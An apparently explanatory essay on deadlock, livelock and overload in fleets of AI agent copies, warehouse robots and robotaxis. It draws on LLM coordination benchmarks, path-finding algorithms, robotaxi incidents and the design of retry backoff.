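One round of messages probably fails because the copies write at the same time and from the same position, so they announce plans that sound compatible but are identical. Further rounds let them read each other's messages and revise their plans. The copies could be told apart by their names. In the three-round runs, they followed their announced plans 76% of the time. The extra rounds took four to five times as many model calls, while the prompt changes added none.

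Telling copies to predict their neighbors' actions worked well here, although prediction did little to separate copies in the experiments on similarity. It may have worked here because the prompt also advised copies to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at the same time.

The fork rule required even-numbered copies to start on the right and odd-numbered ones on the left. It produced the most meals of any condition with five copies, but also the lowest fairness score in the study. Neither figure varied across the 20 runs, so the rule seems to have favored the same seats every time. The software also gave a contested fork to the lowest-numbered copy, which may have added to the imbalance.

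The result for ten copies does not mean that larger fleets are safer. At a round table, deadlock requires every copy to be waiting on its neighbor, so one copy that acts differently prevents it. In a code repository, two copies can deadlock over two files, and the number of pairs that could deadlock rises from 10 with five copies to 45 with ten.

Each condition had only 20 or 30 episodes, so seeing no deadlocks in 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The definition of deadlock was also broad. It included any moment when the copies held every fork and none had two, even though a copy could still have released one, and any episode that ran out of time before every copy had eaten enough. Timeouts explain most of Claude Opus 4.5's 60% deadlock rate when its copies took turns, since they spent about 36% of their actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash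 was tested with the full set of changes, and newer models have replaced all five models tested.

In June 2026, the same researchers tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026). Five copies of each model acted in a random order in each of five rounds. Even without having to move simultaneously, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of 30 episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. These rates and those from the earlier benchmark do not show a trend, because the rules and prompts differ.

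### Locks in a working fleet

The software company Cursor had these problems when it ran hundreds of coding agents on one codebase, as Lin described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). At first, all agents had equal standing and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

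Some agents held the lock too long or never released it. Others failed while holding it, tried to acquire it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that more prompting did not help. The agents rarely used a tool that would have let them wait explicitly for another agent's work.

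This is a company's description of its own system, without counts of each error or a controlled comparison, and the models were those of late 2025 and early 2026. But the failures point to a gap in the usual check for deadlock, which looks for a cycle of agents waiting for each other. If an agent moves on to other work without releasing a lock, the agents waiting for that lock cannot proceed, but the check finds no cycle because the agent holding the lock is not waiting for anything. An operator therefore needs to monitor how long each copy has held each lock, as well as which copies are waiting for which others.

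Some locks are also easy to overlook because tools take them automatically. Lin notes that the version control tool Git and the Rust build tool Cargo both use shared locks. One developer rarely notices them, but hundreds of agents on one machine perform the same operations at the same time. A map of which copies are waiting for which others is incomplete without the locks these tools take.

Cursor next let agents read freely and made a write fail if the state had changed since the agent last read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust. But the agents still avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and the company later gave them separate roles as planners and workers.

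### The remedies and their costs

When the locks each copy will need are known in advance, the simplest way to prevent deadlock is to number all the locks and let a copy request only locks with higher numbers than those it already holds. Software can enforce this rule by refusing any out-of-order request, so it doesn't depend on the copies to follow it. Operating systems have tools that check lock order, such as the "witness" verifier mentioned in the textbook chapter *Deadlocks*.

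A fixed locking order is hard to follow because agents often discover what they need as they work. A copy that holds lock 7 and then finds that it needs lock 3 must release lock 7, take lock 3 and check whether anything has changed in the meantime. Requesting everything at the start also prevents deadlock, but Coffman and colleagues note that resources may then sit unused for long periods. An agent that might touch any file in a repository could have to lock the whole repository.

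Leases deal with locks that copies never release. A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. If a copy crashes while holding a ten-minute lease, the others wait at most ten minutes. But a slow copy can also lose its lease. If it reasons for twelve minutes without renewing, it may then write to a file that another copy has since leased. To prevent this, the lock service can give each new lease a higher number, and the file store can refuse any write with a lower number than the highest it has received. The scaffolding should handle renewal, since agents are unreliable at managing locks, but it should limit the total time so that a copy that is running but stuck can't keep its lease indefinitely.

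Cursor's second approach was optimistic concurrency control, in which copies work without locks and the software checks for conflicting changes only when they try to save. No copy waits for another, so deadlock is impossible, but a copy that fails the check has to redo its work. Redoing a typical database operation takes a few milliseconds, while an agent may have to repeat minutes of reasoning.

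Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured these drawbacks with pairs of agents running the same DeepSeek model. They built ten pairs of office and server-maintenance tasks that were bound to conflict, and ran each pair ten times under each method. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a state that the agents could have reached by working one after the other. Locking and optimistic control corrected most of the errors but lost nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per run, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have in sequence. Optimistic control led to 0.95 restarts per run, and the agents worked at 0.93 times the sequential speed and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

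In one pair of tasks, for example, an agent had to repair a faulty software version on several services in a live cluster, while another had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. Both began by reading widely, and in the locking runs each read took a shared lock, which lets others read but not write. After about 16 seconds, each agent needed to write something the other had locked by reading. The software broke the deadlock by undoing and restarting the second agent's work, and the pair took 53 seconds, compared with 50 when run in sequence. Optimistic control took 64 seconds because the second agent had to discard about 32 seconds of work.

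Without coordination, the pair finished in 32 seconds but left the trial copy on the faulty version. The second agent had read the version number before the first corrected it. The two never wrote to the same object, so giving each agent its own files to write would not have prevented the error. Neither would a check that covers only the file being saved, because the check has to include everything the agent read and relied on.

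Lyu and colleagues propose an alternative that relies on the agents' judgment. The software ranks the agents at the start and lets them work without locks. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, the software notifies the lower-ranked agent, which repairs only the affected work. In the cluster example, this method took 33 seconds and gave the right result. Over all ten pairs, the method was 1.4 times as fast as working in sequence and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In 5 of 100 runs, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered.

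The method also requires software that can undo most actions, because agents' writes take effect immediately. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be undone, so the system delays them until all higher-ranked agents have finished. The experiments used only two agents at a time, so they don't show how many notices and repairs hundreds of agents would generate.

An arbiter is a single process that decides who gets each resource. The symmetry proof doesn't apply to it because the proof assumes there is no central process. Before granting a request, the arbiter can follow the arrows and refuse any request that would close a cycle. At the philosophers' table, it could simply admit four copies at a time, because with five forks at least one of the four can always get both forks it needs.

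The drawback is that every request passes through one arbiter, which can fail or become a bottleneck. If 300 copies each make a request every ten minutes, the arbiter has two seconds to handle each request. A database can easily keep up, and the helpers in the Fermat run claimed their tasks through one. An agent that reads and judges every change is too slow. Cursor tried one, an "integrator" that controlled quality and merged everyone's work, and removed it because hundreds of workers were queuing behind it.

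The choice between these remedies should depend largely on how often copies conflict. Optimistic control is attractive when conflicts are rare, because most copies never have to restart. When most copies need the same few resources, the measurements by Lyu and colleagues suggest that running those tasks in sequence may be just as fast, and it is cheaper and simpler.

### How a careless remedy turns deadlock into livelock

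Suppose the operator adds a timeout to the five philosophers. A copy that has waited ten seconds for its second fork puts the first one back, pauses for five seconds and tries again. No copy can hold a fork forever, so deadlock is impossible. But copies that took their forks together also time out and retry together, so they are in livelock, repeating these steps without eating. The symmetry proof shows that nobody eats under any shared deterministic rule, including one that puts forks back. Leases that all expire at once can also cause livelock.

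Telling copies about one another's changes can also cause livelock. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set x to half of y and another must set y to half of x. If both values start at 8 and the agents work in sequence, the first sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, and they are done. If each agent instead receives a notice of every change and corrects its own value, the first then sets x to 1, the second sets y to 0.5, and they never stop, even though each correction is reasonable given the latest values. Ranking the agents ends the loop because only the lower-ranked one has to respond.

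The usual fix for timeouts is to make each copy pause for a random length of time, chosen by ordinary software because language models randomize badly.

Livelock is harder to notice than deadlock because agents don't wait for long and the logs are full of activity. In the June 2026 experiments, Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes, and only 6% of its attempted actions were the do-nothing action, yet its copies ate no meals in 30 episodes. The model still scored 0.83, close to the best score of 0.87, because the formula rewarded the absence of deadlock whether or not any agent ate. Five rounds left little time to eat, since a meal takes at least three turns, but the other models managed some meals.

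An operator should therefore count finished tasks and raise an alarm when that number stops growing while the copies remain busy. A limit on retries helps too. Lyu and colleagues ended a run and counted it as a failure after the same agent had to start over five times in a row. A working fleet that reaches such a limit could instead switch to running the conflicting copies one at a time.

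## Routing fleets of robots and vehicles through shared space

Unlike a coding agent, which can release its locks when it blocks others, a robot always takes up some floor and can give up one place only by moving into another. It therefore holds one resource while it waits for the next, which is one of the four conditions for deadlock. In robotics, getting many robots to their destinations without collisions is called multi-agent path finding. An agent in this field is anything that moves, and the planning software usually contains no language model. The field has exact definitions and comparable measurements, which research on fleets of software agents mostly lacks.

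### Two robots in a corridor

The map is a graph. Each vertex is a place with room for one robot, and each edge joins two places that a robot can move between directly. Every robot has a start and a goal. Time runs in equal steps, and in each step a robot moves along an edge or waits. If πᵢ(t) is the place of robot i at time t, two robots i and j can conflict in two ways, which *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2026) defines as follows:

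- Vertex conflict: πᵢ(t) = πⱼ(t), so both robots are in the same place at the same time.
- Edge conflict: πᵢ(t) = πⱼ(t + 1) and πᵢ(t + 1) = πⱼ(t), so the robots swap places and meet head-on.

A solution gives every robot a conflict-free path to its goal. Planners usually minimize either the sum of costs, which is the total number of steps in all the paths, including waits, or the makespan, which is the time at which the last robot arrives. The sum of costs suits an operator who pays for every robot's time, while the makespan suits one who can't ship an order until its last item arrives.

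Real robots may need a stricter rule. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019) also describes the "following conflict", in which a robot enters a place that another has just left. Forbidding following conflicts also prevents two robots from swapping places, and it leaves a margin for robots that don't start moving at exactly the same instant.

The simplest failure is two robots meeting head-on in a one-lane corridor. Suppose the corridor has five places, numbered 1 to 5. Robot A has to get from 1 to 5, and robot B from 5 to 1. Either robot alone could drive straight through in four steps, but if both set off at once, they reach place 3 at the same time, after two steps. Waiting only changes where or when they meet. Because they can't pass each other in a single lane, no plan gets both robots to their destinations.

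A siding S that opens off place 3 makes the problem solvable:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Robot B | 5 | 4 | 3 | S | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A waits one step while B gets to the siding, and B comes out behind A. The sum of costs is 11 and the makespan is 6, and no other plan improves on either.

### How the main methods plan

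Prioritized planning, which Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez proposed in 1987, ranks the robots and plans their paths one at a time, so a thousand robots need only a thousand single-robot searches. The first robot takes its shortest path and reserves each place along the way for the time it will be there. Each later robot takes the shortest path that avoids all earlier reservations.

The method can fail on problems that have a solution, such as the corridor with the siding. If A plans first, it reserves the straight path and is at place 3 at time 2. B can't get to the siding before then, so A's reservations force B back into the dead end at 5, where A also has to stop, and B is left with no path. Ranking B first traps A in the same way. Every solution requires the first robot to give way a little to the second, which it never does because it plans without regard to lower-ranked robots.

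Conflict-based search considers such concessions. Sharon, Stern and colleagues described it fully in 2015. It works on a list of candidate plans:

1. Find the cheapest path for each robot alone, ignoring the others.
2. Take the cheapest plan on the list and look for a conflict. If there is none, stop.
3. If A and B are both at place 3 at time 2, replace the plan with two new versions. In one, A may not be at 3 at time 2. In the other, B may not.
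4. Find a new path for the restricted robot in each version, add both versions to the list, and return to step 2.

Every valid plan remains in at least one of the two versions, since A and B can't both be at 3 at time 2. The search also examines plans in order of increasing cost, so the first one it finds without conflicts has the lowest possible cost. In the corridor, the search starts from a plan with a cost of 8 and must eliminate every version with a cost of 8, 9 or 10 before it accepts one with a cost of 11. Without the siding, the search would never stop, because it could always create another version by adding a wait.

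Planning this way can take a long time because each conflict can double the number of versions, so twenty conflicts can produce about a million. Many of these conflicts are equivalent. For example, two robots that cross an open floor at right angles have many equally short routes, and forbidding one meeting point often just moves the meeting to the next. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021) groups equivalent conflicts so that the planner can treat them as one. Methods like *EECBS* (2020) save time by accepting any plan whose total travel time is within a chosen factor of the best. Finding an optimal plan remains NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem in the worst cases.

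Priority inheritance with backtracking, or PIBT, gives up looking ahead. Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2022) designed it to choose only the next step for each robot:

1. The robot with the highest priority picks the neighboring place closest to its goal.
2. If another robot stands there, that robot inherits the high priority and has to choose a place to move to at once. It may push a third robot in turn.
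3. If the pushed robot has nowhere to go, it stays, and the robot behind it tries its own next-best place. This is the backtracking.
4. After all robots have moved, those that have reached their goals drop to low priority and the priority of the others rises.

Each step takes so little computation that PIBT can steer thousands of robots. But it gets stuck in the corridor with the siding, where A has priority and pushes B back to place 5. B then can't leave and A can't enter, and their ranking doesn't change because neither has arrived. PIBT guarantees that every robot eventually reaches its goal only if every edge of the map lies on a loop of at least three places, so that a pushed robot can always keep moving. Even then, the robots reach their goals at different times and may have to move off them again to let others pass.

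### Layouts that guarantee a way through

An operator can choose a layout on which a simple planner can't fail, instead of using a cleverer planner. Čáp, Vokřínek and Kleiner (2015) call such a layout a well-formed infrastructure. Its endpoints are places where robots may stop for any length of time, such as parking bays and loading stations. The layout is well-formed if a robot can travel between any two endpoints without passing through a third.

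The layout comes with two operating rules. Every trip must end at an endpoint, and the operator may not send a robot to an endpoint that another robot occupies or has reserved. Robots plan one at a time, each avoiding the others' reservations, and a valid path always exists. In the worst case, a robot waits at its endpoint until all the others have finished. It can wait there safely because it has reserved the endpoint for as long as it stays. Once the others have finished, they are all standing on endpoints, and the layout guarantees a route around them.

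The siding corridor is well-formed if its endpoints are 1, 5 and S. The direct swap breaks the second rule because each robot's goal is the other's current place. But with three endpoints for two robots, the operator can send B to S, then A to 5, then B to 1. If each trip starts as early as the reservations allow, the trips overlap and produce the six-step plan in the table. One-at-a-time planning, which failed in both orders before, now finds the best solution because there is a spare place to stop and a rule that makes B use it.

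### How many robots a floor can take

A warehouse robot that delivers one item gets another. This lifelong version of the problem has no final arrival, so researchers measure throughput, the number of goals the fleet reaches per time step, instead of makespan. Planners also have to keep up with the robots. The League of Robot Runners, a competition for lifelong planners, ended its 2024 round in March 2025, and *GRAND* (2025) reports that 22 teams took part in the track for assigning tasks to robots. In five of the competition's problems, described in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), a program has one second per step to assign tasks and choose all the moves. Robots also need time to turn, so each vertex in these problems represents a floor cell and a heading, and the 3,276 vertices correspond to 819 cells.

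*Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) measures what happens as robots fill a floor of fixed size. The table gives its results on 128 small maps with randomly placed obstacles for RHCR, a planner that replans every few steps and resolves only the conflicts in the near future. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

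| Robots | Goals reached per step | Steps per goal for each robot | Gain per added robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.625 | 12.8 | |
| 16 | 1.251 | 12.8 | 0.078 |
| 24 | 1.798 | 13.3 | 0.068 |
| 32 | 2.286 | 14.0 | 0.061 |
| 48 | 3.203 | 15.0 | 0.057 |
| 64 | 3.819 | 16.8 | 0.039 |

Going from 8 to 16 robots doubled throughput, so the robots hardly got in one another's way. Each of the last sixteen robots added only half as much as each of those eight had. Total throughput was still rising at 64 robots, but it has to fall eventually, because on a completely full floor no robot can move unless a whole ring of them moves at once. Operators can see this limit coming earlier if they track how much throughput the newest robots add, rather than only the total.

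The limit depends on the planner as well as the floor. In the same paper's tests with 600 robots on a dense map of 64 by 64 cells, PIBT reached 7.8 goals per step. WPPL, which won the 2023 League by using spare computing time to improve groups of paths, reached 10.1. RHCR reached 0.9, although it had been the best planner on the small maps. It had ten seconds for each round of planning and ran out of time in 46 to 49 of the roughly 52 rounds per test. A planner that performs best in a pilot with 64 robots may therefore perform poorly with 600.

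### The reciprocal dance

Some robots have no common planner and avoid one another by local rules. If their rules are identical, two robots that meet are likely to move to the same side and then both move back, as people sometimes do in a hallway. Roboticists call this a reciprocal dance. For example, suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in the middle of a corridor with boxes along the south wall. Their rule is to move to the side with more room, so both go north. They still face each other, and the middle now has more room, so both go back. Their shared rule can keep this livelock going indefinitely.

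Two robots that meet head-on can pass each other if both follow the rule "keep right," even though their instructions are identical. The rule refers to each robot's own heading, so right is north for one and south for the other, and they move to opposite sides. A rule that refers to the shared room, such as "move north," can't break the symmetry because it sends both robots to the same side. Where no rule based on heading fits, each robot can pick a side at random. Each attempt then has a 50% chance of success, and the chance that the robots are still blocked after five attempts is about 3%.

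The dance can also come from overcorrection. Each robot plans as if the other will hold its course, so both swerve fully. Each then detects a clear path and turns back, which puts them on a collision course again. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha (2008) had each robot make only half of the necessary change and leave the other half to its counterpart. This works because the robots are alike and follow the same rule. They still have to agree on which side to pass.

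### Language models at the wheel

Cars in a single lane, by contrast, do best when they all respond in the same way, and a difference between copies can start a traffic jam. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a 230-meter ring at about 30 km/h. Stop-and-go waves formed even though nothing obstructed the road. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, repeated the experiment in simulation with 22 copies of the language model GLM-4-Flash.

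Every half second, each copy read its car's speed, the gap to the car ahead, how fast that gap was closing and the last five seconds of these values, then chose a change of speed. Ordinary software prevented collisions. The 22 cars started evenly spaced around the ring at 30 km/h (8.3 meters per second), and waves formed as they had with human drivers. Average speed fell to 5.4 meters per second, compared with 7.8 when a conventional car-following program drove all the cars, so about 30% fewer cars passed any given point in the same time.

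In the logs, copies made different choices in nearly the same situation. Ten seconds into one run, a copy with a gap of 5.5 meters slowed by 0.1 meters per second, while another with a gap of 5.0 meters sped up by 0.5. In 18% of that run's decision rounds, at least two copies in similar situations changed speed in opposite directions. These small differences shrank the gaps until a car had to brake hard, and the braking passed backward from car to car. Lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.1 barely weakened these braking waves, so an operator can't rely on less random sampling to prevent them.

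Qi and Guan also mixed the copies with conventionally driven cars to find how many it took to start a jam.

| Cars on the ring | Gap at even spacing | Language model cars at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5 m | No jam even with all 10 |
| 14 | 11.9 m | 11 |
| 18 | 8.3 m | 9 |
| 22 | 6.0 m | 5 |

On the fullest ring, traffic jammed in 3 of 10 runs with four such cars, 6 of 11 with five, and all 10 with six.

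Qi and Guan argue that they have found a new kind of instability. They gave the conventional cars random disturbances, delayed reactions and varied driving styles, and none of these produced waves of similar size. But these tests rule out only the causes they tried, at the strengths they tried. Human drivers produce similar waves, and the study used one inexpensive model with one prompt. Its practical advice is better supported than its theory. Careful reasoning by each driver didn't stabilize the line, so the software that controls spacing has to. Qi and Guan suggest that a model that only sets targets for a conventional controller would cause less trouble, but they didn't test this.

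### When robotaxis block the street

Public accounts of robotaxi jams rarely include the vehicles' logs, so some causes are well documented and others are guesses. The robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had one of the first large failures on June 28, 2022. According to internal messages in WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), nearly 60 cars lost contact with a company server and stopped working over a 90-minute period. As many as 20 of them jammed one spot downtown. Cruise had also lost contact with its whole fleet for 20 minutes earlier that year, on May 18. Staff couldn't see where the cars were, and the fault that disabled the cars also disabled the system staff used to steer stopped cars to the curb.

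A single car that lost contact with the server would also have stopped. The fleet-specific failure was that dozens stopped together and blocked one another. It is less clear why so many gathered in one place. Cruise told TechCrunch only that an issue had "caused some of our vehicles to cluster together", a statement that The Drive's *A Swarm of Self-Driving Cruise Taxis Blocked San Francisco Traffic for Hours* repeats. A witness in WIRED's article describes one way a cluster can grow. A week before the June outage, a Cruise car stopped in a crosswalk, and two more later stood behind it.

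The best-documented case is the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation and wait for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that this process worked for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing that the company had about 70 remote assistants. At some point that day, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area.

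Those cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without help, by the regulator's definition. A summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the approach had been effective in smaller outages and that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A single request causes a short delay, but when hundreds of cars send requests at once, they have to wait while others are answered.

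*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo blocked its way, and a transit vehicle that was delayed 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city's records also complicate Waymo's timeline, because firefighters had to move one of its cars at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but that did not clear the cars already on the street, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

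In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith observes from images of the scene that some of the stopped Waymo cars were blocking others. He points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The remote workers were handling requests one car at a time, although this path-finding problem depended on the order in which the cars moved. Smith was partly speculating, since Waymo has not published how it ranks the requests.

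Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark a region as having no power. Cars in a marked region need less help, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a company director as saying that they need not contact remote assistance at all about dark lights. One message to the fleet can replace thousands of separate requests, but an error in that message could affect every car at once.

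On March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, and police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number at no fewer than 100. So many simultaneous stops suggest that a shared component failed, as in Cruise's case, but the police's explanation, "system failure", doesn't identify it.

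In May, empty Waymos kept driving into a dead-end street in Atlanta and turning around. A resident quoted in Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026) counted 50 cars between six and seven one morning. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* attributes this to a routing error. Nothing was blocking the cars. They most likely converged there because the same software and map gave each of them the same bad route, a mistake that might have gone unnoticed in a single car.

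KQED reported that more than 30 Waymos got stuck on July 4 in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks. Waymo cited unplanned road closures, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, which adds that some cars ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow truck. Those cars made the jam harder to clear because they couldn't drive away even if instructed to.

The corridor standoff also occurs on real streets. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a November 2024 video in which two Waymos waited behind a parked van. A third, coming the other way, had stopped beside the van and couldn't easily reverse because a fourth was behind it. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* covers three Waymos that got stuck on a dead-end street in December 2025. The company said two of them had touched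 at low speed while turning. They looked as if they were being too polite, so footage of stopped cars isn't enough to diagnose a reciprocal dance.

### What software fleets can borrow

Reserving resources in advance works for software agents when their needs are predictable. A scheduler can give one copy the test server from 2:00 to 2:10 and another the next ten minutes, and check the whole timetable for conflicts before any copy starts. If a late request doesn't fit, the scheduler can try a different order, as in prioritized planning, but sometimes it also has to move an earlier reservation, as in the siding example.

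Limiting density works almost the same way for coding agents as for warehouse robots. An operator can run 8, 16, 32 and 64 copies on the same repository, count finished tasks per hour and calculate the gain from each added copy, as in the warehouse table. Cursor's twenty agents were far past the sensible limit for their shared lock, so adding more would not have helped, though holding the lock for less time might have.

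Layout may be the most useful idea. In software, an endpoint is a state in which a copy can stop for hours without blocking anyone, for example, when its work is saved on its own branch and it holds no locks. A well-formed workflow lets every copy get from one such state to the next even if all the others are idle or have crashed. A spare test environment serves as the siding. Unlike in a warehouse, an operator can also duplicate the corridor by giving each copy its own clone of the repository, though the conflicts return when the copies merge their work.

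Two assumptions of path planning don't carry over to software agents. Path planners are given the map, whereas a coding agent often finds out which files it needs only after it has begun. Path planners can also define a conflict as two robots in one place, but conflicts between software agents can be harder to see. In Lyu and colleagues' cluster example, one agent relied on a value that the other was about to change, and a timetable of writes would have shown no conflict.

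The planners above also assume that each move takes one step. A coding task may take thirty seconds or thirty minutes, so a reservation for 2:00 to 2:10 may lapse while its holder is still working. Warehouse robots have a milder form of this problem when a wheel slips or a person walks by. Hönig and colleagues (2019) handled it by keeping the planned order in which robots pass through each place but letting the times change. When agents' speed is hard to predict, an operator can likewise assign them an order instead of time slots, so that a slow copy delays those behind it but doesn't collide with them.

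## Keeping the fleet from overloading what it shares

Fixing the order of use is enough when only one copy at a time can use a resource. Most of what a fleet shares can serve several copies at once, up to a limit, and the operator has to keep total demand below that limit. The copies won't do this by themselves, because one copy rarely comes near the limit and usually can't see what the others are using.

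### Adding up the demand

If each of N copies uses a resource for s minutes in every T minutes, an average of N × s/T copies use it at once. Copies that started together may all need it at the same time, which raises the number to N. The table compares the two cases for 100 copies, using invented figures. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Shared resource | Use by each copy | Average demand | Demand if all coincide |
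|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | 2 calls a minute, 20,000 tokens each | 4 million tokens a minute | 2 million tokens at once |
| Database connections | 5 connections for 6 minutes an hour | 50 connections | 500 connections |
| Memory for compiling | 2 GB for 3 minutes an hour | 10 GB | 200 GB |
| Test machines | 1 machine for 6 minutes an hour | 10 machines | 100 machines |
| Disk | 3 GB all the time | 300 GB | 300 GB |
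| Human reviewers | 1 change an hour, 10 minutes to review | 17 reviewers | 17 hours of work at once |

An operator should plan for the last column unless something keeps the copies apart.

Model services often limit both requests and tokens per minute. A fleet tends to reach the token limit first, because an agent usually resends its whole context with every call. *HiveMind*'s default settings for one provider allow 50 requests and 80,000 tokens a minute. At 20,000 tokens a call, the whole fleet can make only four calls a minute.

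Human reviewers are a shared resource that is easy to overlook. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 80 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in 12 hours. If each took ten minutes to review, keeping up would have required about 14 people working for the full 12 hours.

A fleet can also fail while using much less than a service's total capacity. *HiveMind* reports a run on April 15, 2026, in which 11 copies of Claude Code shared one network proxy and one API key, the credential that identifies a customer to a model service. Three copies lost their connections and died after using about 45,000 tokens each. The paper suggests that all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart, but it doesn't report testing this.

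### Why copies must not retry together

Suppose a service that can handle 100 requests a second fails briefly while 1,000 copies need it. If each copy retries every 5 seconds, they send 1,000/5 = 200 requests a second, twice what the service can handle. If each copy instead waits a random time between 0 and 60 seconds before every attempt, the average wait is 30 seconds and they send 1,000/30, or about 33 requests a second.

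The peak loads differ by more than these averages do. Copies that failed at the same moment also retry at the same moment, so under the 5-second rule they send 1,000 requests in one burst and then nothing for almost five seconds. Random waits, known as jitter, spread the requests out. The rate starts at about 17 requests a second, climbs to about 45 after a minute if the service is still down, and then settles near 33.

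A common alternative is exponential backoff, in which a copy doubles its wait after each failure. This lowers the average rate but doesn't separate the copies. If all 1,000 wait 1 second, then 2, then 4, their retries still arrive together. Suppose the service accepts 100 requests from each burst and refuses the rest. It needs ten bursts to serve all the copies, and the tenth comes 511 seconds after the first. The service is idle for most of that time, because the requests amount to only ten seconds of work.

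Backoff works when the wait is random over the whole range, such as 0 to 1 second, then 0 to 2, then 0 to 4. The range should also be long enough for the size of the fleet. A thousand requests take this service at least 10 seconds, so spreading them over a shorter range overloads it.

Some formulas contain too little randomness. The one in *HiveMind* sets the wait before attempt k to

min(longest wait, base × 2ᵏ + a random time between 0 and base)

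With a base of one second, copies that failed together retry within a second of each other, no matter how long they have waited. Once the doubled wait reaches the maximum, the random part disappears. This does little harm in HiveMind, where one central program makes all the retries and limits how many run at once, but it would be a poor rule for 1,000 separate copies. A service creates the same problem if it gives every refused copy the same 30-second wait.

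Copies can also synchronize when nothing has failed. Charapko (2024) describes an application in which a timer made every active client run a resource-intensive database transaction at the same time each day. The database worked well until the timer went off, and then it stopped working. A fleet in which every copy runs the full test suite at midnight has the same fault. Giving each copy a random start time removes it.

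### Overloads that outlast their cause

Sometimes a service stays down after the original problem has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave such cases a common name and framework. In a metastable failure, a brief trigger overloads a system, and the overload causes extra work that keeps the system overloaded. Brooker (2021) reviews the paper favorably but objects that it overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering and health care already knew of such failures.

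The 1,000 copies can produce one. Suppose each normally makes a request every 20 seconds, or 50 a second in total, half of what the service can handle. A copy that gets no answer within 5 seconds gives up and sends its request again. Then the service freezes for 30 seconds while its queue keeps accepting requests.

1. Within 20 seconds, every copy is waiting, and together they send 200 requests a second.
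2. When the service resumes, about 4,500 requests are in the queue, which is 45 seconds of work.
3. The service takes the oldest request first. The copy that sent it gave up long ago and ignores the answer.
4. New requests arrive at 200 a second and the service completes 100, so the queue keeps growing. Every answer comes too late, and no copy makes progress.

The service is now running at full capacity but doing no useful work. With random waits of 0 to 60 seconds after each timeout, the same freeze would leave a backlog of about 1,300 requests, and the service would catch up in about 20 seconds.

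Bronson and colleagues call a system stable if it recovers from a temporary overload by itself, and vulnerable if it runs well but a large enough trigger could cause a lasting failure. Here the boundary is 500 copies, because 500 copies retrying every 5 seconds send exactly the 100 requests a second that the service can handle. An operator who watches only normal load would see a fleet of 1,000 using half the capacity and conclude there was room for more.

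Huang, Magnusson and colleagues found in experiments that the size of the trigger matters too (*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, 2022). In the example, a two-second freeze would leave about 100 requests waiting, and the service would answer them before any copy gave up.

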